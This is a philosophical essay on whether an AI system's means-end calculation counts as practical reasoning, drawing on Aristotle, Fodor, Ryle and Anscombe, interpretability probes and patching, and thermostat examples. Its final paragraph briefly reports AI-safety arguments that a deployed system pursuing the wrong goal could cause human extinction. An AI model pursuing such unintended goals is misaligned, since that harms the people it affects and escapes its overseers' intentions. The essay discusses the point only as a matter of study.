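# Can a machine's calculation of means to ends count as practical reasoning?

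## What practical reasoning is and what an if-then calculation would be

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. Suppose someone wants tea. She sees that she will need boiling water, so she fills the kettle and switches it on. The tea is her end, the outcome she acts for, and filling the kettle is a means, something she does to bring that end about. Practical reasoning concludes in an action or an intention to act, whereas theoretical reasoning concludes in a belief. For example, she could look at the kettle and the clock and work out that the water will boil at ten past six, even if that makes no difference to what she does.

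The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* entry describes practical reason as a general human capacity to decide, through reflection, what to do. People also describe machines in terms of means and ends. They say that a chess program gives up a bishop in order to win a queen, or that a software agent opens a file in order to find a password. Such a description might report a calculation inside the machine, or it might only be a convenient way of talking about the machine's behaviour. To tell which, we need a fairly exact idea of what the calculation would be, and the oldest candidate comes from Aristotle.

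In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle compares acting to drawing a conclusion from two premises, except that the result is an action rather than a further truth. One premise is about what is good and the other about what is possible. For example, someone who thinks tea would be good and sees that she has water and a kettle fills the kettle. Philosophers call this pattern the practical syllogism. Aristotle adds that people act quickly when they skip obvious premises. A man who believes that walking is good for men does not stop to consider that he is a man.

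In one of Aristotle's examples, a creature wants to drink, perceives a drink and drinks, with no "if" involved. In another, a man who needs a coat reasons that if he is to have one, he must first have something else, and for that another thing, until he reaches something he can get now. Of the two, only the coat example has the form of a calculation from end to means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium* (2025) says that Aristotle never used the phrase "practical syllogism", and it rejects the traditional reading of the syllogism as a description of human deliberation. On its account, the syllogism explains what sets any animal moving, namely the perception or thought of something it desires. Means-end deliberation is then just a more demanding way for humans to arrive at the thought of such an object. Other scholars read the passage differently, but if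 the entry is right, Aristotle does not support the view that every purposive movement depends on working out a chain of means.

### Action or intention

Jonathan Dancy and Christine Korsgaard, among others, still defend Aristotle's claim that the conclusion of practical reasoning is an action. Their critics point to cases in which something prevents the action. In *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning*, John Brunero describes a person who finds it getting too dark to read. She intends to turn on the light, knows that she must flip the switch, and intends to flip it, but a sudden paralysis stops her arm. She does not act, yet her reasoning seems complete. John Broome concludes from such cases that reasoning alone can take a person only as far as an intention, and that acting on it also requires physical ability.

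Joseph Raz turned the same argument against intentions. A weak-willed person may reason impeccably to the judgement that she should go to bed, and then fail to form the intention. It would be odd to ask her when she is going to finish her reasoning. Raz therefore holds that practical reasoning concludes in a belief about what one has reason to do. Brunero replies with plainer cases, which for the tea-drinker look like this:

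- Intention: I shall make tea.
- Belief: I shall make tea only if I boil water.
- Intention: I shall boil water.

If the telephone rings after the second line and she never reaches the third, she has left her reasoning unfinished. That is hard to reconcile with Raz's view, and it seems enough to show that an intention can be a conclusion. (Brunero allows beliefs about what one has reason to do as conclusions too.) But she is not required to go on to the third line. If she discovers that the kettle is at the bottom of an unopened packing case, she may reasonably decide that she does not want tea that much.

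The dispute affects where to look for the conclusion of a machine's reasoning. On the action view, the conclusion is what the machine does. On the intention view, it would have to be a state inside the machine that functions as an intention. Such a state would settle what the machine will do and would remain even if something blocked the output, as the intention did in the paralysed reader.

### Fodor's model of considered action

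The American philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the if-then idea its clearest statement, in a book of 1975. Fodor (2006), in *The Language of Thought*, a reprint of the book's first chapter, breaks a considered choice into these elements:

1. The agent is in a certain situation. (It is six o'clock, she is in the kitchen, and she wants something hot.)
2. The agent believes that certain options are open to her. (She could use the kettle, use a saucepan, or go without.)
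3. The agent predicts the probable consequence of each option. In Fodor's words, she "computes a set of hypotheticals", each of roughly the form: if I do this here, then, with a certain probability, that will follow.
4. She ranks the consequences by preference.
5. Her choice depends on the preferences and the probabilities together.

Fodor does not specify the rule for the last step. The best-known rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the maximizing conception, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose tea is worth 10 to her. The kettle works 95 times in 100, and the trouble of using it subtracts 1. The saucepan works 99 times in 100, and the trouble of using it subtracts 3. The kettle's expected utility is 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 and the saucepan's is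 0.99 × 10 − 3 = 6.9, so she uses the kettle. If she then learns, even without trying it, that the kettle blows the fuse every other time, its expected utility drops to 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and she uses the saucepan instead.

An if-then calculation is a process in which a system represents an available act and its likely consequence, and selects the act because of that consequence. A system that predicts consequences but acts on other grounds does not qualify, and neither does one that reliably selects the useful act without representing its consequences.

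The model requires the agent to represent her situation, her options, and possible outcomes, most of which will never happen. She must also represent her own behaviour as behaviour of a certain kind. Fodor illustrates this with a slip of the tongue. The Reverend Spooner asks, "Will nobody pat my hiccup?" when he means to ask somebody to pick his hat up. To explain what he did, we have to cite the sentence he intended, because that was the one whose consequences he valued, and then add that a mechanical failure occurred in producing it. Fodor was arguing against behaviourism, which explains behaviour as trained responses to the environment. A behaviourist must treat a considered act as a response to actual inputs, but people seem at least sometimes to act in response to possible outcomes.

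Fodor meant his account to cover only some behaviour. He grants that people do not always contemplate their options or weigh the likely results, and says it is enough for his purpose that "some agents are rational to some extent some of the time". In a footnote, he adds that it is logically possible that angels are rational by reflex, their behaviour matching their beliefs without any such process. He claims that creatures like us in fact need something like these steps to make our behaviour match our beliefs. This is an empirical hypothesis about organisms, and it is weaker than the thesis that anything that pursues a goal must be calculating.

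### Three things "implicit" can mean

Few people who fill a kettle can remember doing any if-then calculation. A defender of the stronger thesis will answer that the calculation was implicit, but "implicit" could mean at least three different things here.

Saying that someone made an if-then calculation may mean that the calculation took place without her noticing. For example, a tea-drinker fills the kettle while talking on the telephone. Some process in her brain represents the filled kettle and the boiling water that will follow, and selects the movement because it leads to them. She could not report this process, but it happened at a particular time, and a good enough account of her brain would mention it. Fodor's model allows for such cases because the computations he describes may go on in the nervous system without being anything the person would say she was thinking.

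It may also mean that she has a cached policy, which is a stored mapping from situations to acts. Past consequences shaped this mapping, but she acts on it without representing any consequences at the time. Over a thousand evenings, filling the kettle led to tea, and each success strengthened the link between walking into the kitchen and reaching for the tap. Tonight the sight of the kitchen is enough to make her reach for it. If the earlier learning counts as calculation, only its result is still present when she acts.

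Practical reasoning may also mean only that a person's movements have a means-end order. An observer can say that a woman making tea is turning the tap in order to fill the kettle, filling the kettle in order to boil water, and boiling water in order to make tea. As Elizabeth Anscombe held, all of that can be true of her whether or not anybody worked it out. An observer can say something similar about the kettle, which switches itself off in order not to boil dry. Inside it, steam heats a metal strip until the strip bends and breaks the circuit.

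An if-then calculation and a cached policy lead to different actions when the facts change. Suppose a woman wants to boil water, and her housemate has told her that the kettle's heating element burnt out this morning. If she is running an if-then calculation on what she knows, she takes the saucepan at once. If she is following a cached policy, she fills the kettle anyway, and keeps doing so until enough failures have changed the habit. The means-end order doesn't predict which she will do, since it fits both actions. The test is good but not conclusive, because someone who does calculate may have forgotten what the housemate said, and someone acting from habit may have a second habit triggered by the word "broken".

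A cached policy can produce an act for the sake of tea without calculating that the act will lead to tea. This undermines the common argument that if someone filled the kettle for the sake of tea, she must have reckoned, perhaps without noticing, that filling it would lead to tea.

### Two questions, and why one answer is not enough

Behaviour is goal-directed, in the broad sense, if it adjusts to bring about a particular outcome, whatever produces the adjustment. Does every goal-directed act presuppose an if-then calculation? And are we justified in attributing such a calculation to a machine, given how machines compute?

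Answering the first question does not settle the second. If the answer to the first is no, it follows only that some goal-directed acts happen without calculation, and we would still have to examine each machine to see whether it calculates. A yes would help more, but how much depends on the grounds for it. Fodor's grounds are empirical and concern organisms, and a silicon chip may not need what a nervous system needs to behave sensibly. Someone might instead say yes on conceptual grounds, holding that nothing counts as an act unless a calculation lies behind it. The doubt about machines then becomes a doubt about whether they act at all or merely produce outputs that suit a goal.

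Philosophers also disagree about what justifies attributing a mental state or process. Realists attribute one because they hold that an internal state or process of the right kind exists, while instrumentalists do so because the attribution explains and predicts behaviour, as in what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Fodor was a realist. He held that anyone who accepts a psychological model must accept that the states it mentions exist, and he had little patience with people who used such models as a manner of speaking.

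Even a realist who finds an if-then calculation inside a machine may hesitate to call it practical reasoning. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) contrast accounts of reasoning that require the reasoner to take her premises to justify her conclusion with those that require only the right sort of computation over representations. The calculation might also belong to a part of the machine rather than to the machine itself. Fodor similarly conceded that the processes he described, though they may go on in an organism's nervous system, are not in the most direct sense things the organism does.

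### Looking inside a neural network

Answering the realist's question requires looking inside the machine, and most of the machines now in dispute are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. If a unit receives 0.5 and 2, with weights 3 and −1, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, the unit outputs 0. If the first input were 1 instead of 0.5, the unit would output 1. The weights are set during training by an automatic procedure, which measures how badly the network does on examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, often across billions of examples.

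A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. It adds one token to the text, then runs again on the longer text. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass and uses a fixed amount of computation. The numbers the network's units compute during a pass are called activations. Activations change with every input, while the weights ordinarily stay fixed after training.

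Training might store a mapping from situations to acts, or it might equally store a procedure that computes, for each new input, what various acts would lead to. So the fact that past results shaped a network's weights doesn't show that the network can only be a cached policy. Millière and Buckner warn against a closely related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a language model only predicts tokens because it learned by predicting tokens. We have to study a trained network to find out whether it contains a stored mapping or a procedure for computing outcomes.

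The most common tool for this is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. In Millière and Buckner's example, a language model completing "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". To test whether the activations encode that the subject is plural, researchers collect many sentences, record the activations at some layer, and train a probe to tell from these alone whether each subject is singular or plural. If the probe also does well on sentences it did not see in training, the information is present at that layer. Researchers keep probes simple because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a sufficiently powerful one can score well by exploiting noise even when the activations hold no such information.

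Even when a probe correctly finds information in a model's activations, later layers may never use it. To show that they do, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the activations and observe whether the output changes as predicted. In the grammar case, Millière and Buckner cite work in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. Another method is activation patching, which *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates on a network that labels recorded sounds. The experimenters save the activations from one run, start a second run on a different input, and replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If the score for "vacuum cleaner" changes, that component contributes to the label.

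Experiments have found information in networks that the networks did not use for their answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count with high accuracy from the parts of the network's state that corresponded to the objects, yet patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar split in a language model judging statements true or false. When the experimenters disturbed some of the features a probe relied on, the probe's verdict changed but the model's answer did not. A smaller set of features influenced both. More data does not always help. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), standard linear probes on a toy network picked out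 directions that failed under intervention even when the researchers fitted the probes on every possible input.

Interventions such as patching show that some part of the network matters to the output, but without a probe it may be unclear what information that part carries, so the two methods work best together. Fodor asked for much the same combination in brains, counting information as available to an organism when the neural event that encodes it helps to cause behaviour.

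Whether a system performs an if-then calculation also depends on what its information is about. Othello-GPT is a small network that researchers trained only on transcripts of Othello games. Probes can read the state of the board from its activations, and when researchers altered the activations to flip a square, the network's next move changed to suit the altered board. So it uses a representation of the board. But the board is the present situation, the first item in Fodor's model, and Millière and Buckner point out that there is no evidence that the network plays out future moves to see where they lead. Its choices might still come from a learned policy that takes an internal picture of the board as its input. Evidence of an if-then calculation would have to concern the later items in Fodor's model. Researchers would have to find a state that encodes what a possible move would bring about,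 and show that changing this state changes the network's move while the represented board stays the same.

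## Skilled and habitual human action: whether calculation lies behind every act

A typist types the word "because" in less than a second. A fielder runs twenty metres and catches a ball. A chess grandmaster glances at the board and immediately moves her knight, attacking her opponent's king and rook together. Each act serves an end, but none of these people is aware of having worked anything out. Someone who thinks that every goal-directed act presupposes an if-then calculation must say that all three calculated without noticing it.

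*On the Motion of Animals* offers some support for this. Aristotle remarks that the mind does not stop at an obvious premise, and concludes that we do quickly what we do without reflection. The grandmaster's thinking might then have the same steps as a slower player's, except that she passes over most of them. She can usually supply the missing steps if asked. When we ask why she moved the knight, she says "to win the rook", and she is right. If the rook had stood one square further along, she would have left the knight where it was. It is natural to infer that she had the connection between the move and the rook in mind all along.

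The inference is weaker than it looks, because the board is still in front of her when we ask, and she may be working out the connection in order to answer us. The typist can say why she typed the word, but she may be unable to say which finger she uses for the letter C until she moves her hands. Aristotle's passage does not settle the matter either, because it goes on to describe the arousal of desire as a substitute for inquiry or reflection, which is different from reflecting quickly. Later in the same book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle compares an animal to a city with good laws. Once the city is in order, its citizens do their jobs out of habit and need no king to instruct them, and the parts of the body likewise do their work by nature.

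### The regress arguments

One version of the calculation thesis holds that a person must reason before she acts. Philosophers have attacked it by arguing that she could then never begin. The pattern comes from Lewis Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.

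The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles therefore asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and has Achilles write it down as another premise. He still does not accept Z, so Achilles needs him to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then E. Months later Achilles is still adding premises, and his notebook is nearly full.

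Someone who wants tea could get stuck in the same way. She believes that filling the kettle will lead to tea. Suppose that before acting she also needs the thought that a person who wants tea and believes this should fill the kettle. She will then need another thought to connect that one with her desire and belief, then another, and she will never fill the kettle. At some point she has to act on what she thinks without consulting a further thought.

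The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle built a general argument on Carroll's puzzle. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) describes a pupil who understands the premises and conclusion of an argument and recites that the conclusion follows, but still cannot see that it does. Ryle writes of the pupil, "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason." For Ryle, knowing a rule of inference is being able to draw the inference, not knowing an extra fact.

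Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, directs the argument at what he calls the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, anyone who does something intelligently does two things: she considers some proposition about what to do, and then she puts it into practice. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person acts intelligently only if she first considers what to do, and considers it intelligently.
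2. Considering what to do is itself something she does, and she can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So before she considers what to do, she must intelligently consider how to consider it, and so on without end.
4. People do act intelligently, and nobody gets through an endless series first.

The first premise must therefore be false. The argument depends mostly on the second, which Ryle supports by showing how thinking can go wrong. A man about to swim out to a drowning person has to think of the one relevant maxim among thousands. If a cooking recipe comes to mind instead, his thinking is silly. Even with the right maxim, he has to apply a general statement to this particular sea and swimmer. Similarly, a soldier can agree with every strategic principle in Clausewitz and still be a poor general if he can't apply them.

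In the 1946 paper, Ryle dismisses Aristotle's practical syllogism as circular, because a person would have to do the syllogising intelligently. This objection is fair only if the syllogism describes something a person does before acting. Ryle also denies that knowing how to cook is just knowing many if-then truths about which actions lead to which results. He argues that a man could accept all of these truths, and even teach them well, while cooking badly, and that a good cook may never have considered any of them. He also argues that people arrive at such truths by generalising from experience, which already takes know-how because it can be done soundly or rashly.

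Two later versions of the regress concern acting for a reason. Christine Korsgaard imagined a man whose conditioning makes him put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His beliefs and desires cause his action, but he does not act rationally, and conditioning him to use a drinks machine would make him no more rational. She concluded that a person acts for a reason only if she recognises something as a reason and that recognition moves her. Peter Railton objected that conditioning might also produce the recognition. If the person needs a second act of recognition to make the first properly her own, she needs a third to make the second her own, and so on.

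Korsgaard has since answered that the principle of taking the means to one's end is not another premise to recognise, because a person follows it simply by acting. This stops the regress by allowing that someone can follow a principle without first recognising a reason to follow it. But then it is hard to see why someone must recognise a reason to fill a kettle in order to fill it for a reason.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary. Their argument is that deliberating is itself a voluntary activity, and people perform voluntary activities for reasons. If acting for a reason always depended on deliberating, then deliberating would depend on earlier deliberating, without end. They think a similar problem arises if the deliberation took place long ago, or is merely something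 the person could have done. In their view, these non-voluntary processes are at work everywhere, and people rely on them even when they occasionally use deliberation as a tool.

The regress arguments refute the claim that every intelligent act, or every act done for a reason, needs a prior act of reasoning. They do not show that most acts lack one. A single unreasoned step at the start of each chain is enough to stop the regress, so the typist might still reason before each word, provided she does not also reason before that reasoning. Arpaly and Schroeder go further in claiming that non-deliberative processes are everywhere. Their claim is reasonable, since processes that can start a deliberation for good reasons could presumably also start an ordinary act such as making tea, but it is supported by how well it explains ordinary behaviour. Ryle likewise relies on observation, noting that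 people who make good jokes generally cannot state any rules for making them and that nobody argues himself into finding something funny.

### Computation that nobody performs

The regress arguments also do not rule out the hypothesis that an automatic computation in the brain lies behind every act. Ryle knew that his opponents would say the prior thinking was very swift and could pass unnoticed. This reply fails because even a swift act of considering can be performed well or stupidly. But a computation in the grandmaster's motor cortex is not something she performs, and she does not have to do anything else first for it to go well, so the second premise of Ryle's argument is false of it.

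Jerry Fodor had made this reply in 1968, with a comic picture of a little man in the head who looks up instructions for tying shoes. If the little man needed instructions for reading instructions, he would never finish. So Fodor proposed that the instructions break down into elementary operations, which the nervous system carries out without further instructions. Carroll's puzzle supports the same arrangement, because something has to get from premises to conclusion without consulting another premise, and a physical mechanism in a brain or a computer can do that.

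Jason Stanley, who defends intellectualism (the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts), gives a related reply. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle’s “Intellectualist Legend” in Historical Context*, notes that Stanley also accuses Ryle of attacking a straw man. Brian Weatherson, in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016), reconstructs the argument that Stanley has to answer:

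1. To act intelligently, a person must first trigger a stored representation of something relevant that she knows.
2. Triggering the representation well is itself an intelligent action.
3. Some actions, such as chess moves, are intelligent.

Stanley rejects the second premise. He says people trigger representations automatically, and that this can go well or badly but cannot be intelligent or stupid. Weatherson thinks it can be, so he rejects the first premise instead. Forgetting a friend's birthday, for example, is automatic but can still be stupid. In another of his cases, Billy asks Suzy whether a party will succeed. Parties that Jack attends usually fail, and Jack is on the guest list, but Suzy remembers that he is away in Ohio and says the party will go well. It was smart of her to think of that, and it would have been stupid to spend time ruling out an alien invasion.

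I think he has the better of the argument about the word "intelligent".

However, the dispute does not affect the hypothesis about the brain. A regress arises only when whatever meets a requirement must itself meet the same requirement. The claim that every act has a computation behind it places no such requirement on the computation, because the computation is not an act, whether or not it counts as smart.

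Carl Ginet's example from 1975 is more useful for if-then knowledge. A man leaving a room automatically turns the doorknob and pushes. According to Ginet, the man exercises his knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, though he formulates no such proposition. That seems right, and it shows that a person can act on if-then knowledge without reasoning. It does not show that a calculation took place, because we would say that he knows how doors work either way. He may turn the knob because he represents the door being open, or years of opening doors may have left him with a cached policy that the sight of the door triggers.

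Even a full if-then calculation has to start from something uncalculated. On Fodor's model, the agent compares the options she believes she has, so something must first supply those options. Weatherson gives the example of Oscar Wilde saying he wished he had made some remark, and the painter James McNeill Whistler replying, "You will Oscar; you will." Whistler cannot have considered every possible reply, even unconsciously, because there is no end to them. He chose from a short list at most, and much of his wit lay in having a good list. Even in chess, where a position usually allows fewer than a hundred moves, human players do not give each move equal attention.

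Knowing about an option does not guarantee that a person will consider it. In an example from Weatherson, Bob is struggling with a puzzle about functions on the rational numbers. He knows that restating such puzzles in terms of pairs of integers often helps, and he would say so if asked. But nobody asks, the thought never occurs to him, and he never solves the puzzle.

### Catching, typing and the instant move

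Whether an automatic if-then calculation lies behind a given act is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one skill to another. A fielder, for example, can reach a ball without predicting where it will land, even though the task seems to require that prediction.

Without air resistance, a ball travels forward at a steady speed v. If it stays in the air for a time T, its height at time t is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). For a fielder standing at the landing point, the tangent of the angle at which he looks up is the height divided by the distance, or gt/2v, which grows at a constant rate. If the ball is going to pass over his head, the growth speeds up, and if it is going to fall short, the growth slows down. So if he runs backwards or forwards to keep the growth steady, he will arrive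 where the ball comes down. When Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders in the 1990s, the way they ran fitted this strategy.

A fielder who runs like this adjusts his movements to catch the ball, so his behaviour is goal-directed. His brain is certainly computing something, but the strategy doesn't require him to represent where the ball will land or what would happen if he ran faster, so it involves no if-then calculation. He may still make such a calculation at other times, for instance when he loses sight of the ball and has to guess where it will reappear.

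Typing looks more like a cached policy. Someone who changed her password yesterday types the old one today, although she knows it will not work. We say that she typed it automatically, and we say the same when she types prose fluently. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, distinguishes these two uses of the word. We can use it to explain how someone succeeds without paying attention, or why a performance goes wrong. He thinks that Ryle's sharp division between intelligent skills and blind habits depends on conflating the two uses. If so, the typist's fluency and her mistake may come from the same mechanism.

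The typist may fit a picture of rational agency that Small, in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, describes as widely accepted, in which practical reasoning goes on up to a certain point and then skill takes over. She may have reasoned about which word to use but typed its letters by skill. The grandmaster may have looked a move or two ahead very fast, or she may have recognised a pattern from thousands of earlier games, and we cannot tell which from her own report. In experiments on habit, psychologists change what an act leads to and observe whether the behaviour changes at once.

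### Anscombe's order

In section 42 of *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe says that the practical syllogism would in general be absurd as an account of actual mental processes. She finds it interesting because it sets out an order that is present whenever someone acts with an intention. Her best-known example is a man who is moving his arm up and down, operating a pump, filling a house's water tank and poisoning the people inside. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping, and if we ask why he is pumping, he can answer that he is filling the tank. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action, but he need not have gone through the series in his head.

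*The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small 2022) explains how Anscombe understood the parts of the syllogism. A farmer thinks, "They have good Jersey cows in the Hereford market, so I'll go there." Her wanting a Jersey cow is the end that makes the premise relevant, not a further premise. If she wanted to ruin the farm, the same fact could be a reason to stay away. The premises show what use the action is. Anscombe does say that in practical reasoning the agent's immediate action is "calculated" as a way of getting what the agent wants, and she refuses to count "He killed my father, so I shall kill him" as practical reasoning because it contains no calculation. Given section 42, "calculated" seems to describe the action's relation to the end, not an earlier event.

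Something must still make the order true of one act and false of another. Suppose a woman at a party wants tea and also wants to get away from a tedious guest. She goes into the kitchen, which serves both ends, but she may have gone only to get away from the guest. In 1963, Donald Davidson used the difference between having a reason and acting because of it to argue that reasons are causes.

The woman's own answer to the question "Why?" is good evidence of this order, and Anscombe gave it a central place. On Anscombe's account, a person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing, and why, without having to observe herself. A kettle that switches itself off has no such knowledge, so Anscombe's order applies to fewer cases than the bare means-end order that an observer can find in a machine. But the woman's answer cannot make it true that her action has this order. Speaks (2004), in *A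 guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, objects that people who deceive themselves about their motives still act intentionally. He also suspects that acting intentionally explains the knowledge, rather than the reverse. On this view, because he is walking to the refrigerator intentionally, he can know without looking that he is doing so.

A better candidate is what she would do if things were different, such as whether she would put the kettle on or leave by the back door if the guest followed her into the kitchen, and whether she would go back if there were no tea. This is close to Ryle's view that to call an act purposeful or careful is to make testable claims that explain and predict behaviour, not to report a hidden act that came before it.

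A realist will ask what makes those conditional facts true. Something about the woman surely does, but it need not be a process. A fuse would melt under a heavy current because of what its wire is made of, and this is true even while no current flows. Similarly, her standing desires and beliefs could make it true that she would leave by the back door, even if she calculated nothing on the way to the kitchen. She might calculate only when the guest appears. If she copes sensibly with many unfamiliar changes, that is evidence that she can calculate when she has to, but it does not show that she does so every ordinary evening.

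### Acts done for no further end

Some intentional acts do not even have the order that Anscombe described. In 1991, Rosalind Hursthouse described what she called arational actions. For example, a woman overcome by hatred scratches out the eyes in a photograph of her rival. She does it intentionally and would not do it without the emotion, but she isn't trying to achieve anything. She doesn't believe that it will hurt her rival, and she may not expect to feel better. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, compares this case with that of someone whistling while he works. In her view, both seem to act purposefully without having a purpose in mind.

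Defenders of the belief-desire model, notably Michael Smith, reply that the woman wants to scratch out the eyes and believes that she can do so by moving her nails in a certain way. On this account, the act does have a small means-end order. She also adjusts, trying again if her nail slips. O'Brien says that purposeful behaviour typically follows a trajectory, so that some events count as disruptions of it, and scratching at a photograph fits that description.

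So Hursthouse's case refutes the claim that everyone who acts intentionally has chosen the act for what it will lead to. It leaves open whether the woman's brain represents the effect of each stroke, the same empirical question that arose about the typist's fingers. The whistler is a better counterexample for this purpose, because whistling the tune is all he is doing, and the tune is not a later result of his whistling.

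### Boghossian's taking condition

Even if experiments revealed an if-then calculation behind some fluent act, some philosophers would hesitate to call it reasoning. In 2014, Paul Boghossian proposed that a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it because of that. He calls this the taking condition, and it distinguishes inference from mere association. For example, whenever a gloomy man thinks "I am having so much fun", he may then think of how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he does not infer the second from the first because he does not take the first to support it.

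Critics argue that the condition restarts Carroll's regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, it looks just like the Tortoise's premise C. The person would have to combine this belief with her premises to reach the conclusion. That would be another inference, and by the same condition it would need another taking. Small compares the debate with Anscombe's criticism of the idea that a special act of mind carries a person from premises to conclusion.

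One response is that the taking consists in following a rule as one moves from premises to conclusion, rather than in a separate belief. Boghossian favours something like this, but he doubts that anyone can explain rule-following in simpler terms and is inclined to treat it as basic. That avoids the regress but leaves largely unexplained how the gloomy man differs from someone who really infers.

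If practical reasoning also requires taking the consequence to support the act, an if-then calculation in the grandmaster's brain could fall short of reasoning, since a represented consequence can merely cause her move. But the taking cannot be a further judgement that she must make before she moves, or she would never move. If it lies in how she gets from the position to the move, she may meet the requirement in an instant, and philosophers who want to deny that a machine meets it will have to explain what that process involves.

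## Thermostats and general-purpose agents: when reaching a goal requires a model of consequences

We cannot open up a grandmaster to see whether she calculated, but we can open a thermostat. Suppose one controls the heating in a room, has a set point of 20 °C, and follows this rule:

- If the reading is 19 °C or lower, turn the heat on.
- If the reading is 21 °C or higher, turn the heat off.
- Otherwise, leave the heat as it is.

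When the room is at 17 °C, the thermostat turns the heat on and leaves it on until the room reaches 21 °C. The heat then stays off until the room cools to 19 °C. At 20 °C the heat may be on or off, depending on which of these two limits the room reached last.

This behaviour is goal-directed in the broad sense, since the heat stays on for longer if someone opens a window. The thermostat's rule has an if-then form, but it links a reading to a response, whereas an if-then calculation links an act to what would follow from it, as in "if I turn the heat on, the room will get warmer". Nothing in the thermostat represents that consequence. An engineer chose the rule because she knew that turning the heat on would warm the room, so she did the calculation herself, before anyone installed the thermostat.

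The difference matters when an act stops having its usual consequence. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. When the reading falls to 19, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on, and the room cools to 15. The reading never reaches 21, so the thermostat never switches it off. A device with a model of what its switch does could compare the predicted rise in temperature with the actual fall, correct the model, and switch the air conditioner off.

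Such a device can be simple. Suppose a programmable thermostat has measured that the heating warms a room by 1.5 °C an hour. The room is at 17 °C, and the owner wants it at 20 °C by seven o'clock. The thermostat computes what the temperature would be at seven for each possible starting time. Starting at six would give 18.5 °C and starting at five would give 20 °C, so it starts at five. It has represented several available acts with their consequences and selected one because of its consequence, which is all that an if-then calculation requires.

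### McCarthy's beliefs and Dennett's stance

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a simple thermostat has beliefs, though he admitted that the claim was partly a provocation. He ascribed to the thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He thought that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

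McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat had only a modest benefit. But thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, and the same three beliefs describe them all. When his own house became too hot upstairs, he supposed that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. It turned out that neither was mistaken and that a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. McCarthy saw no reason to add that the system knew it couldn't.

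This ascription does not credit the thermostat with an if-then calculation. McCarthy says that the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on, and that no reasoning takes place in it. Without a belief about whether the heat is on, it can hardly have one about what turning the heat on would do. So we can ascribe beliefs and a goal to a machine while denying that it works out means to ends. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* also describes a program that would come closer to working them out. It would store sentences about the world, including the effects of actions, draw inferences from them, and do whatever it concluded would advance its goals.

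Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a general method for making such ascriptions. We treat a thing as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. We then predict that it will do what would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett contrasts this with predicting a thing's behaviour from physics or from what its designer built it to do.

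On Dennett's account, the intentional stance is useful when it gives us reliable predictions that we could not easily get in another way. We could predict that a lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is standing in the best place in the world and wants to stay there, but we knew already that it would not move. The stance adds little for the plain thermostat too, because its three-line rule predicts everything it does. It is much more useful for a chess program, whose moves would be hopeless to predict from its circuits. Dennett held that the stance picks out real patterns in behaviour, so the beliefs are not a mere fiction, and that being a believer consists in being richly and reliably predictable in this way.

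In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an online essay about agency, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether the stance can tell us how AI will behave in new situations. Arguments that AI could cause human extinction assume that a system will do something new once it is deployed. People usually explain this by saying that the system will be pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts what the system does, Shah asks why we should expect it to keep doing so. Everything observed so far fits the stance, but none of it involved human extinction. Shah accepts the stance as an account of the human concept of agency, but he thinks that predicting behaviour in new situations requires something else, such as details of the mechanism or of what training tends to produce.

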